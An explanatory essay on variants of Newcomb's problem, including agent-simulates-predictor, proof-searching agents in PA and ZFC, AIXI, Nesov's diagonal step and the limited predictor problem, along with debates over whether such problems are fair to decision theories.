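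To avoid giving millions to two-boxers, the predictor has to foresee what the agent will do after refusing. Suppose it fills the box only if it expects the agent both to refuse and to one-box, and it is right about each with probability 0.9, independently. Refusing and one-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $810,000. Refusing and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $91,000, so two-boxing after refusing is no longer the better choice.

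This predictor still penalises looking itself, so an agent that looks and one-boxes regardless can expect only $90,000. Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, so refusing to look helps the agent only if it leads the agent to one-box.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Causal decision theorists may have a way to get the million without committing in advance or changing their theory. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the agent may be that copy, in which case one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box.

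Some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory which lets a choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The reply was that no cause works backwards in time. The predictor scans the original, runs the copy, bases its prediction on what the copy chooses and fills the box accordingly, and then the original chooses. The agent just doesn't know whether it is the original or the copy. This kind of uncertainty is ordinary. Someone might know that they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

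The argument also requires the copy to care about the original's winnings, since the copy will never spend any money itself. Neal (2006) suggests in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that this requirement may be easy to satisfy. If you had planned to give the money to charity, you and your copy want the same thing. Neal also answers Nozick's argument about the friend who can see into the box and would advise taking both boxes. If you are the copy, the friend may not exist. If the friend does exist and understands the situation, they will advise taking one box.

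The argument can still work if the predictor is only 90 percent accurate. Neal points out that the simulation could be nearly perfect and the errors could come later, from a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box. A copy that one-boxes then raises the chance of a full box from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth $800,000 on average, so the agent should one-box if its probability of being the copy is above 1 in 801. Errors in the simulation itself are more damaging. If the copy tends to go wrong when the agent thinks of a particular argument, an agent that has thought of it can't assume the copy will make the same choice.

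An agent that looks into the box may still not know whether it is the original or the predictor's copy, because the predictor can show the copy an imaginary million. An agent following CDT might therefore one-box even when it sees the million. In Drescher's version, the predictor needs to run the copy only on the case where the million is there. An agent that sees an empty box can then conclude that it is the original and take both boxes, as UDT recommends.

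An agent and a predictor that each run the other in full can never finish. So an agent that does finish simulating the predictor can infer that it isn't a copy inside the calculation it has just run, which it couldn't infer from looking in the box. CDT then recommends taking both boxes. An agent that refuses to simulate can still think it might be the copy. For a causal decision theorist who accepts the argument, refusing may be worth something even after the original's box has been filled or left empty, because it preserves the uncertainty that makes one-boxing reasonable.

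None of this applies if the predictor only reasons *about* the agent. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor relies on a psychological examination that is right more than 60 percent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. The examination doesn't simulate the agent's choice, so the agent can be sure that it is the original. Its choice then has no effect on the prediction, and CDT again recommends two-boxing.

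Neal thinks that anyone who takes the paradox seriously should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. This demand is reasonable if the predictor is supposed to be almost infallible about human beings, but it is much easier to meet if the agent is a computer program with a known decision rule. A predictor far weaker than the agent couldn't run a full copy of the agent's calculations. So the agents best able to simulate their predictor have the least reason to think that they are simulations themselves.

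## 2010 to 2015: the agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher described what happens when an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) has far more computing power than its predictor. People now call his version of Newcomb's problem "agent simulates predictor", or ASP. Drescher credits Wei Dai and others with similar earlier cases framed as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

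*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the stronger player can compute the weaker player's move. Whatever that move is, the stronger player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so it defects. The weaker player can't run the stronger player's calculations, but it can foresee the defection, so it defects too. Both get 1 when they could have had 2. In ASP, the predictor is the weaker player, and it cooperates by filling the box.

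### How the agent ends up with $1,000

Drescher's predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail. It relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much computing power the agent has. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's computation and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1 for the agent. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the agent conditions on, including its own choice.
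3. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better than one-boxing, whichever forecast the agent has found, so the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and will simulate it. It can go through the first three steps itself without running the agent, and it concludes that the agent will two-box.
5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

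An agent too weak to complete the first step would still regard the forecast as depending on its choice. It would one-box, and a predictor that understood this would fill the box. The stronger agent therefore ends up with $999,000 less because it has more computing power.

UDT chooses a policy before taking in any observations, but this doesn't prevent the loss in ASP, because the agent calculates the forecast rather than observing it. It does so while still working out which policy is best, so it already knows what is in the box by the time it compares policies.

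Some readers thought the problem was contradictory. We work out what the predictor does by assuming that it foresees the agent's choice, but we work out what the agent does by assuming that the forecast stays the same whatever the agent chooses. The predictor therefore seems to be both reliable and unreliable.

But the predictor doesn't have to make a mistake. It forecasts two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes. The mismatch appears only when the agent considers one-boxing, which it will reject. It assumes that the box would still be empty, and so imagines an error that the predictor doesn't make. The objection points to something odd in how the agent evaluates one-boxing, but the rules of the problem are consistent.

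Another complaint was that a forecast the agent can compute is like a rock with "two-boxing" written on it. The agent takes both boxes because of the inscription, and it can hardly do better. Drescher agreed that the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision in the sense of "depend" that UDT used at the time. But the dispute was about whether an agent should decide by that sense of dependence, so UDT's own answer couldn't settle it. The comparison also leaves out that the predictor reasons from the agent's decision theory and would reach a different conclusion about an agent with a different theory.

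One reader asked why the agent couldn't skip computing the forecast and decide in the ordinary way, knowing that the predictor would foresee this too. A person in the agent's position probably could. The challenge was to write a general decision procedure that would do this without a special instruction for this one problem. The formal versions of UDT at the time had no way to stop computing early.

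### AIXI

People have similarly claimed that a predictor needs only a short argument to see that AIXI will two-box, even though no real computer could run AIXI. AIXI is an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2001. It considers every program that could have produced its past observations in response to its past actions, gives more weight to simpler programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

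Each program that AIXI considers takes AIXI's next action as an input. In a program that resembles ordinary physics, the opaque box is already full or empty when that input arrives. AIXI tries both actions in the same program and finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The predictor can work this out and leave the box empty, and AIXI may well work out that the predictor has done so.

Critics of the claim replied that AIXI also considers programs in which its action determines what is in the box. AIXI sees the contents only after it chooses, so these programs can fit everything AIXI has observed. If AIXI had strong evidence that forecasts match choices, it might give these programs enough weight to one-box. Supporters answered that these programs are needlessly complicated, because everything else AIXI has observed suggests that the contents of closed boxes don't change.

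The dispute is hard to settle because Newcomb's problem doesn't quite fit AIXI's model of the world. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a model dualistic if the agent affects its environment only through its actions and the environment has no other information about the agent. Such a model is accurate for a program that plays chess, but not for one whose source code a predictor may have read. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) describes the same restriction in AIXI. The environment's response can depend on past events and AIXI's action, but not on the policy that led to that action.

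AIXI therefore can't represent a predictor whose decision to fill the box depends on AIXI's policy. It has to explain the predictor's success in some other way, and its choice depends on which wrong explanation its experience leads it to favour. If it has always taken both boxes and always found the opaque one empty, "the box is always empty" explains its whole record. The claim that AIXI two-boxes is plausible given that history, but it doesn't follow from AIXI's definition alone.

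### Two searches for proofs

Drescher's argument doesn't specify how the agent and the predictor reason. In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev replaced both with programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent has a full description of its situation, including the predictor's program and its own. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000", then takes the action with the highest proven winnings.

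According to Soares and Fallenstein, this design is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent which other programs contain copies of it or reason about it. If its choice affects what those programs do, the agent may be able to prove this. The design also has a well-known hazard, because in logic a false premise implies anything. An agent that could prove it won't one-box could also prove that if it one-boxes, it gets a million dollars, or nothing, or any other sum.

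Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that avoids this by searching for the best outcomes first and acting on the first proof it finds. If this agent proved that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, and it would then take the act. The proof that it wouldn't take the act would then be wrong, which can't happen if the agent's axioms are consistent. However, they warn that the agent may fail to find the proofs it needs when others are searching for proofs about what it will do. The predictor in Slepnev's model searches for such proofs.

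The model works as follows:

- The agent generates every proof up to length M and takes the act with the highest proven winnings.
- The predictor generates every proof up to length N, which is much smaller than M. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly.
- The predictor has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent.

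M has to be very large for the agent to be sure of simulating the predictor. With an alphabet of k symbols, there are k^N strings of length N, and the predictor may have to check all of them. A proof that writes out this search could be exponentially long in N. The agent's search is even longer, so the predictor can't follow it line by line and needs a shortcut.

Let X be the number of dollars in the opaque box. The predictor can reason like this:

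1. The agent has room to write out the predictor's entire computation, so it will prove that the box contains X, whatever X turns out to be.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. Suppose that the agent one-boxes anyway. It must then have found another proof, which shows that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000.
4. If the agent really does one-box, its proof system can also prove that it does, by writing out the agent's computation. The system would then prove that the agent gets X and that it gets more than X + 1,000, which is a contradiction.
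5. The extra axiom says that the agent's system never proves a contradiction. So the agent will two-box.

None of these steps uses the value of X, so the predictor can complete the argument before deciding what to put in the box. The argument is also short enough to fit within N. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty. The agent then proves that one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it takes both boxes.

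To do better, the agent would have to prove that one-boxing leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing. This means showing that the predictor can find a short proof of the agent's choice. But the agent's choice comes at the end of an enormous search, and the agent cannot know in advance that a small part of it will be enough.

One reader suggested letting the agent reason about the length of its own proofs. It might prove that relying on any proof longer than N leaves it with at most $1,000, and so prefer a shorter proof that promises a million. Slepnev's agent can't act on this discovery, because its program tells it to collect every proof up to length M and follow the highest figure. Finding the long proof does no harm in itself. The agent could compute X and still one-box if it had a rule that told it to ignore the result, but it has no such rule. (In 2012 Nesov proposed that the agent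 should settle on one-boxing before it has time to compute X.)

### Is the extra axiom unfair?

The predictor knows that the agent's proof system is consistent, but the agent doesn't know that the predictor's is. Some readers thought this gave the predictor an unfair advantage. Giving the agent a matching axiom would remove this asymmetry, but it would also make both systems inconsistent.

The reason is Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that the agent's system and the predictor's system could each prove that the other is consistent. The agent could then reason that if its own system contained a contradiction, the predictor's system could verify the proof of that contradiction and so prove that the agent's system is inconsistent. But the predictor's system also proves that the agent's system is consistent,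 so it would contradict itself, and the agent has already proved that it doesn't. The agent's system would therefore have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

So at most one of them, the agent or the predictor, can have the axiom. It seems arbitrary to give it to the predictor, and without it the predictor couldn't complete the last step of its argument. But removing the axiom would make the agent richer only if the predictor fills the box when it finds no proof either way, which Slepnev's original description didn't specify. In that case the agent would leave with $1,001,000. If the predictor instead leaves the box empty, the agent computes that X is 0 and takes both boxes, as before.

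The agent loses to any predictor that fills the box only after proving that the agent will one-box, as long as the predictor never proves anything false and the agent can simulate it. Suppose that such a predictor filled the box. The agent would compute this, prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and take both boxes. The predictor would then have proved something false, so the box must be empty. The extra axiom explains how a weak predictor can be certain that the agent will two-box, but the box would also be empty if the predictor were merely unable to prove that the agent will one-box.

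### Exchanging the proof systems

Patrick LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) studies the role of axioms and computing power by giving the agent stronger axioms or more computing power, giving the predictor the other advantage, and then swapping them. It uses two standard proof systems: Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of basic axioms about the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as the foundation for mathematics. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove the same about ZFC.

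The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to a particular payoff, trying $1,001,000 first, then $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. It takes an act as soon as it finds such a proof for it, and it two-boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will one-box or that it will two-box, and acts on the first one it finds. If neither proof exists, it leaves the box empty.

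| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Two-box | $1,000 |

Both cases rely on a lemma about programs that return either 1 or 2 within a known number of steps. For any such program, ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because PA is sound. If the program returns 1, then PA proves it, because a proof in PA can trace the computation step by step. The ZFC proof is short because it only has to show that this PA proof exists, without writing it out.

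The lemma applies to the agent in case 1. ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box if it finds that PA proof. So the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000.

The agent can't prove in ZFC that any action leads to $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing does, it would take both boxes, PA would prove that it had, and the opaque box would be empty, so ZFC would have proved something false. For similar reasons, it can't prove that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000 or that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The first proof it finds therefore shows that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The agent one-boxes, the predictor finds a PA proof of this, and the opaque box is full.

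In case 2, the predictor has the limited search, so the lemma applies to it. The agent can run this search in full. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that it does, and the agent finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that too, and the best result the agent can prove is that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. Slepnev said that this case closely resembles his 2011 model, and LaVictoire agreed.

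### Trusting the predictor without running it

LaVictoire calls case 1 "agent trusts predictor". The agent can't run the predictor's search, which has no length limit, but it can prove that PA is sound and therefore that the forecast will match its choice. This proof is the formal counterpart of believing that Newcomb's predictor is accurate, and it lets the agent connect one-boxing with a full box without first learning whether the box is full. An agent that reasoned only in PA would have no obvious way to do this, because it couldn't rule out that the predictor had proved something false.

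However, the agent in case 1 does not solve Drescher's problem, because swapping the proof systems also swaps the agent's and the predictor's computing power. In case 1 the predictor can run the agent, as in many ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem. The agent can simulate the predictor only in case 2.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which LaVictoire wrote up from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, shows that the two results don't depend on a limit on proof length. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It can also tell whether a statement has a proof, because a program can search for a proof and stop when it finds one. A second-level oracle can tell whether a program will stop even if that program can consult a halting oracle.

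This version pairs ZFC with the halting oracle, and a weaker system, PA + Π₁, with the second-level oracle. PA + Π₁ consists of PA and every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass this test", where checking any single number takes a limited amount of work. The consistency of PA is one such statement, because it means that no whole number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction.

Whether the agent in case 1 one-boxes depends on which ZFC proofs exist. A statement that no proof of a certain kind exists has the form "all whole numbers pass this test", so PA + Π₁ can settle what the agent will do. ZFC proves that PA + Π₁ is sound and decides such statements correctly. The rest of the argument is as before. An agent with ZFC and the halting oracle one-boxes and finds the million. If the agent and the predictor swap systems and oracles, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000.

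The oracles also remove a technical worry about the earlier version. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* noted that the PA proof that writes out a program's computation is longer than LaVictoire had estimated, because each line must record the contents of the program's memory. The commenter called the point unimportant, and the proof's length makes no difference when both sides can search every proof in their system.

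### Is two-boxing right for an agent that can't verify the predictor?

In both Slepnev's model and LaVictoire's case 2, the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's system is consistent. Another commenter on LaVictoire's post suggested that two-boxing might therefore be the right choice. The agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. It knows only that a certain computation has a certain result, and that this result determines what is in the box. A person with no reason to think that a forecast would match their choice would also take both boxes.

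The same commenter still worried about how the agent reaches this choice. In case 2, the agent's system proves that if the agent one-boxes, it gets nothing, but doesn't prove that if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000. Both statements are trivially true in logic because the agent won't one-box, so proving both or neither would be less misleading. Proving only the first makes an empty box look like the result of one-boxing.

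A third case shows that the agent can end up with only $1,000 even when it can verify the predictor. Here the agent has both advantages, because it searches ZFC proofs long enough to simulate the predictor, while the predictor searches only PA proofs up to length N. The agent can prove that the predictor never proves anything false. But if the predictor filled the box, the agent would compute this and take both boxes, and the predictor would have proved something false. So the box is empty. The agent computes that too, and the best result it can prove is $1,000 for two-boxing.

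This agent has every reason to trust its predictor but still doesn't get the million. Trusting the predictor would help only if the agent relied on the forecast matching its choice without also using the forecast itself. The agent in case 1 has to reason this way because it can't run the predictor's search. An agent that can run the search needs a rule that makes it decide before it gets the result or ignore the result afterward.

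## 2012: deciding before there is time to simulate

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, proposed that an agent with far more computing power than its predictor should decide early, after using only a small share of that power. The predictor might be able to follow a thousand steps of the agent's reasoning, even if it could never follow a trillion. Deciding early prevents the agent from computing the forecast, which would only have led it to take both boxes, and gives the predictor a chance to see that the agent will one-box.

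The agent in this proposal refuses to simulate the predictor so that the predictor can easily predict it. A person could do this by resolving to stop thinking, but a program needs an instruction that tells it when to stop. Slepnev's 2011 agent did nearly the opposite, collecting every proof up to an enormous length before it acted.

### Guarding a search for a limited time

Nesov uses the diagonal step, the same method Scriven's chooser used to defy its predictor. Nesov adds a time limit and uses the step to keep the agent from learning something too soon.

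He first applies it to the agent's own choice. An agent that proves it won't one-box can also prove that one-boxing pays nothing, and it might two-box for that reason, which would make the misleading proof correct. To prevent this, the agent follows an extra rule that if it proves it won't take some act, it immediately takes that act. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so an agent with a sound proof system will never find such a proof while following this rule.

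In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a copy of the agent, Nesov can work out how long the instruction has to last. The agent needs a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000. Both follow from the rules of the game, without any analysis of the agent's program. Let L be the length of the longer proof. Suppose there were also a misleading proof, no longer than L, that one-boxing pays nothing. Together with the correct proof, it would show that the agent won't one-box, since one act can't have two payoffs. This combined proof would be slightly longer than 2L. If L is 500 symbols, the agent only has to follow the instruction until it has checked all proofs up to a little over 1,000 symbols. It can't find the combined proof in that time, so the misleading proof doesn't exist, and the agent acts on the two correct ones.

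One reader pointed out that this time limit is part of the agent's program, so changing it might change the length of the proofs the agent needs, and there might be no limit that is long enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen for some agents. It doesn't happen in the ordinary problem, because the two proofs don't depend on the agent's program. The worry is more serious when the predictor forecasts the choice by analysing that program, as in ASP.

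### Hiding the forecast from the agent

For ASP, Nesov changes the predictor slightly and gives the agent a second diagonal step, this time about the forecast:

1. The predictor searches for a proof that the agent will one-box. It fills the box if it finds one and leaves it empty otherwise.
2. The agent runs its own search for M steps. If it proves in that time that the predictor expects one-boxing, it two-boxes.
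3. Suppose the agent did find such a proof. The predictor would then have proved that the agent one-boxes, but the agent would two-box, so the predictor would have proved something false.
4. If both proof systems are sound, this can't happen. The agent therefore finds no such proof in its first M steps.

The second line looks self-defeating, because in Drescher's problem an agent that would take both boxes on learning that the million is there doesn't get the million. Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast two-boxing. Nesov answered that the instruction is meant to make the forecast of one-boxing unpredictable for a while, but not impossible. The predictor can still fill the box, provided the agent can't show within M steps that the predictor will fill it.

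Wei Dai was not satisfied. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a proof of this exists, because a proof can trace the predictor's program line by line. The proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time, so an agent that goes through every proof up to a sufficient length will find it. Dai couldn't see how the diagonal step could prevent this, except by stopping the predictor from forecasting one-boxing at all.

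Nesov replied that M is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could run, and that the agent chooses before it has used enough steps to simulate the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs for a million steps and the agent could run for a trillion, but the agent guards its search for only 10,000 steps and decides within them. The proof that traces the predictor's program exists, but it is at least a million lines long, so the agent chooses long before it could reach that proof.

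To choose one box that early, the agent needs some other reason. Nesov hoped that it could find a short proof that if it one-boxes, the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent can know this without knowing whether the box is full. He found the same pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players who hide everything about their choices do worse. Each player has a reason to cooperate if it can prove that the other will make the same choice, even if neither knows in advance what that choice will be.

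Dai also asked how the agent is supposed to know which parts of the world to avoid predicting, since no program comes labeled as the predictor. Nesov acknowledged that he hadn't described a complete decision procedure, and suggested that the agent might treat every fact this way if it could. Perhaps an agent controls an event when it can predict the event only after assuming a particular choice of its own. On this account, an agent that simulates the predictor loses control of the box by learning what is in it.

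The diagonal step doesn't show that the agent gets the million. It rules out an early proof that the box is full, but there would be no such proof if the box were empty either. Nor does it stop the agent from proving early on that the box is empty, in which case the agent would two-box and the forecast would be correct. To get the million, the agent has to find its conditional proof quickly, and the predictor has to find a proof about an agent that is itself reasoning about the predictor. Nesov listed a proof that both succeed as an open problem. (Arguments of this circular kind usually rely on Löb's theorem in logic, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) later adapted that theorem to reasoners with limited resources.)

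Another suggestion from 2012 would let the agent one-box even after computing the forecast. The agent would first look for other programs in its world that must give the same answer as it does. If it proved that the predictor was one of them, it would calculate its winnings by changing both answers together. It would get $1,000,000 if both answers were "one-box" and $1,000 if both were "two-box", so it would one-box.

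Slepnev had considered something similar and found that it could fail even in the ordinary problem. There are many true descriptions of how the agent's winnings depend on its choice, and some are useless. If the agent two-boxes, then "the agent gets $1,000 whatever it does" correctly states its winnings. An agent that proved this description first would see no advantage in one-boxing, so it would take both boxes and thereby make the description correct.

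### The limited predictor problem

Less than two weeks after Nesov's proposal, Slepnev published a simpler problem and gave Dai much of the credit for it. In the limited predictor problem (LPP), the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps, instead of searching for proofs, and forecasts whatever the agent chooses in that time. If the agent hasn't chosen by then, the predictor assumes that it will two-box.

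| | Agent chooses within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent can't get the million in this problem if it simulates the predictor step by step before choosing. The predictor's calculation includes running the agent, so it lasts as long as the agent's deliberation, up to the limit of N steps. The agent can't choose until it has reproduced that whole calculation, so it always runs past the limit. It then finds the box empty and takes both boxes for $1,000.

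A program with the single instruction "one-box" gets the million, but Slepnev wanted one program that could read the description of a problem and work out what to do. It should still succeed if somebody swapped the labels on the two acts or added irrelevant comments to the code. Such a program needs time to read and reason, so Slepnev allowed N to be as large as necessary. He expected to find a program that would succeed whenever N was above some fixed number. Whether that is possible turned out to depend on what other help the agent has and on how N is written.

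### When thinking takes no time

Slepnev first considered an agent with a halting oracle, which lets it find out immediately whether a statement has a proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes how such an agent chooses:

1. It asks whether its proof system shows that it won't take some act. If so, it takes that act.
2. Otherwise, it asks what winnings the system can prove for each act.
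3. It takes the act with the highest winnings.

The first instruction is the diagonal step again, but with an oracle it needs no time limit. It rules out misleading proofs for the same reason as before, so a sound system proves only the correct figure for each act.

If the agent tries four possible payoffs for each of the two acts, it asks the oracle at most ten questions, including the two in the first instruction, so the proof system can establish a small limit on its running time. The predictor has an oracle too, so it can run the agent's program and ask the same questions. If N is above this limit, the system can prove that the predictor will finish and forecast the choice correctly. The agent then learns that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.

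The oracle makes the problem easy because the agent's hardest reasoning takes only one step, which a predictor with the same oracle can reproduce. This case shows that the agent's method of choosing is sound, but not how an ordinary computer could keep its reasoning short enough.

### When the limit is too long to quote

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself. Slepnev found that an exhaustive search fails for most values of N, however large they are.

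The failure occurs when N is algorithmically random, meaning no description of N is much shorter than its digits. Most numbers are like this. The predictor's program has to contain N, because N determines when it stops. Any proof about what the predictor will do has to include that program, so the proof is at least as long as N's digits.

Suppose N is a random number with 100 binary digits, so it is at most about 10^30. A proof that quotes N is longer than 100 binary digits. An agent that tries every string in order of length must first try all 2^100 strings of exactly 100 binary digits, which is more than N, so it will use up its N steps before it reaches the proof. The predictor will have given up by then and left the box empty.

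Raising N doesn't help, because doubling it gives the agent twice as many steps but also adds a digit to the proof, which doubles the number of strings the agent has to try before reaching it.

This result is about agents that try every possible proof in turn. The agent needs the simple fact that N is larger than the number of steps it will take. A person can see at a glance that a number with 100 binary digits is larger than the number of steps in a short calculation. An agent with a special method for comparing its running time with N could do the same, but its designers would have chosen that method with this kind of problem in mind. Slepnev was looking for a general procedure that would find the argument by itself.

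### When the limit has a short definition

An enormous number can have a short definition, such as 10^(10^10), which has ten billion zeros when written out. If N has a short definition, a proof can use that instead of the digits, and the agent may find the proof long before step N.

Slepnev's agent for this case keeps track of its own running time. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this act and finish within this many steps, I will get this much money". Once it has a proof for each act, it sets L to the length of the longest proof it needed. It then searches all proofs up to a greater length, f(L), for a proof that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. Otherwise, it takes the act with the highest proven winnings. The search up to f(L) is the diagonal step, and the agent sets its limit itself, so nobody has to know L in advance.

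Let g(L) be an upper limit on how long all this takes. The agent gets the million whenever N is greater than g(L).

Slepnev's example is f(L) = 10^L. If proofs use an alphabet of ten symbols, the number of strings the agent has to check grows as follows:

| L | f(L) | Strings to check, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10^10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10^1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 10^(10^1,000) |

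So g(L) is doubly exponential, meaning that L appears in the exponent of an exponent. If the longest proof the agent needs has 1,000 symbols, the agent will finish in time if N is, for example, 10^(10^(10^4)). This number, 10^(10^10,000), is vastly larger than the last figure in the table, but its definition takes up very little of the proof.

No physical computer could carry out even the 10^100 checks in the second row, so the result is only about what is possible in principle. The fast growth comes partly from Slepnev's choice of f. He picked a fast-growing function to make it easier to prove that the agent behaves as intended. Readers suggested that f(L) = L + 1 should be enough, and he agreed that it would probably work in practice. With f(L) = L + 1, a 1,000-symbol proof would require checking about 10^1,001 strings, which is still impossible, but the number of checks is only singly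 exponential in L.

One reader asked why the agent's statements have to mention running time explicitly, since any proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 must already depend on the agent finishing within N steps. The reason seems to be that without the explicit condition, the agent would have to prove that it will finish in time. That depends on which proofs it will find and when, which the agent can't easily establish in the middle of its search. With the condition included, there is a straightforward proof that if the agent one-boxes within N steps, the predictor's run will reach that choice and the box will be full. The agent can prove this without knowing how long it will take. Slepnev admitted that the matter was tricky, and the reader eventually agreed that a proof without the explicit condition might not be short.

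### Choosing how long to run

UDT, as usually described, chooses only a program's answer. Slepnev pointed out that a program can choose other facts about itself in the same way, such as its running time. It can work out how its winnings depend on its answer and running time together, then choose both. If it proves that one-boxing within N steps pays $1,000,000, it can one-box and stop within that limit.

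To do this, the program needs access to its own code and a reliable count of the steps it has taken. With these, it could also control how much memory it uses, waste time deliberately, or run for an even number of steps if somebody paid for that.

The LPP doesn't require anything so elaborate. Giving the same answer sooner never lowers the agent's winnings, so the agent only has to avoid being late. Slepnev's program also works on other problems of this kind, including the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where running time makes no difference.

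On this view, refusing to simulate the predictor is part of the agent's decision, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule against simulation. It compares "one-box after a short calculation" with "take both boxes after a long one", and the first pays more. It has to make this comparison quickly, because if working out the best running time took a calculation longer than N, the agent would get the answer too late to use it.

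A causal decision theorist would say that neither the agent's choice nor its running time can cause the box to be filled. Slepnev's agent "chooses" its running time in the same sense that a UDT agent "chooses" what the predictor's copy does, so anyone who rejects the UDT agent's kind of choice has no reason to accept this one.

### Is it fair to reward an agent for how it computes?

In the LPP, an agent that one-boxes at step N gets $1,000,000, while an agent that makes the same choice much later gets nothing. Some people think a problem with this feature is unfair, and that failing it doesn't count against a decision theory.

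Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in *Functional Decision Theory* that no agent can do well in every problem, because any way of thinking can be punished by a problem designed to punish it. Their example is a problem that punishes every agent except those that choose alphabetically. If a judge gave $1,000,000 only to agents that picked the first option in the alphabet because it came first, an agent that one-boxed to get the million would get nothing, even though "one-box" comes before "two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares argued that Newcomb's problem is different, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to its reasons.

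Chris Leong accepted that defence of Newcomb's problem, but asked in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2019) whether it also covers ASP. The predictor in ASP can predict only agents whose reasoning is simple enough. Two agents might both one-box and still get different amounts because the predictor could predict only one of them.

Slepnev replied that ASP didn't seem fair in spirit to him either. It didn't fit any of the three classes of problem he had defined and considered fair to UDT, which included problems about programs with a halting oracle. He hadn't managed to define a fair class for programs without an oracle, and left open whether a better definition might include ASP. An earlier comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had already called ASP slightly unfair, along with versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players differ. UDT's supporters had a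 good account of problems where the useful proofs are easy to find, but not of ASP or these versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dai defended ASP by arguing that a problem is fair if it captures something about real situations. He regarded ASP as a simplified model of bargaining, in which being better at predicting the other side can leave you worse off. Leong answered that reality can be unfair too. In some games, the other players have a reason to gang up on anyone who becomes too rational, and that isn't a flaw in any decision theory.

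As another commenter observed, an agent that wants money can't win the prize in the alphabetical problem unless it stops choosing for the sake of money. In ASP, however, the same agent might succeed by finding a short enough argument for one-boxing. Its desire for money gives it a reason to keep its reasoning short, and a suitable program could act on that reason.

The LPP is easier to defend than ASP. In the LPP, any two programs that give the same answer after the same number of steps get the same amount, whatever goes on inside them. If an agent can choose its running time, the LPP rewards only the agent's choices. In ASP, two programs might both one-box after 1,000 steps, and the predictor might find a short proof about one but not the other. The payoff then depends on whether the program's structure is easy to analyse, which is closer to rewarding a way of thinking.

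Judging an agent by how long it takes is not unusual. Russell and Subramanian (1995) use the term "calculative rationality" for the ability to arrive eventually at what would have been the rational choice when deliberation began. They consider this of limited value in practice, because an agent with this ability can still behave nothing like a rational one. A chess program that finds the best move after its time has run out loses the game. But a critic of the LPP can reply that a chess player faces a real deadline, whereas the agent in the LPP can take as long as it likes once the boxes are in front of it. Only the predictor's time is limited, and the agent gets less money because of that limit.

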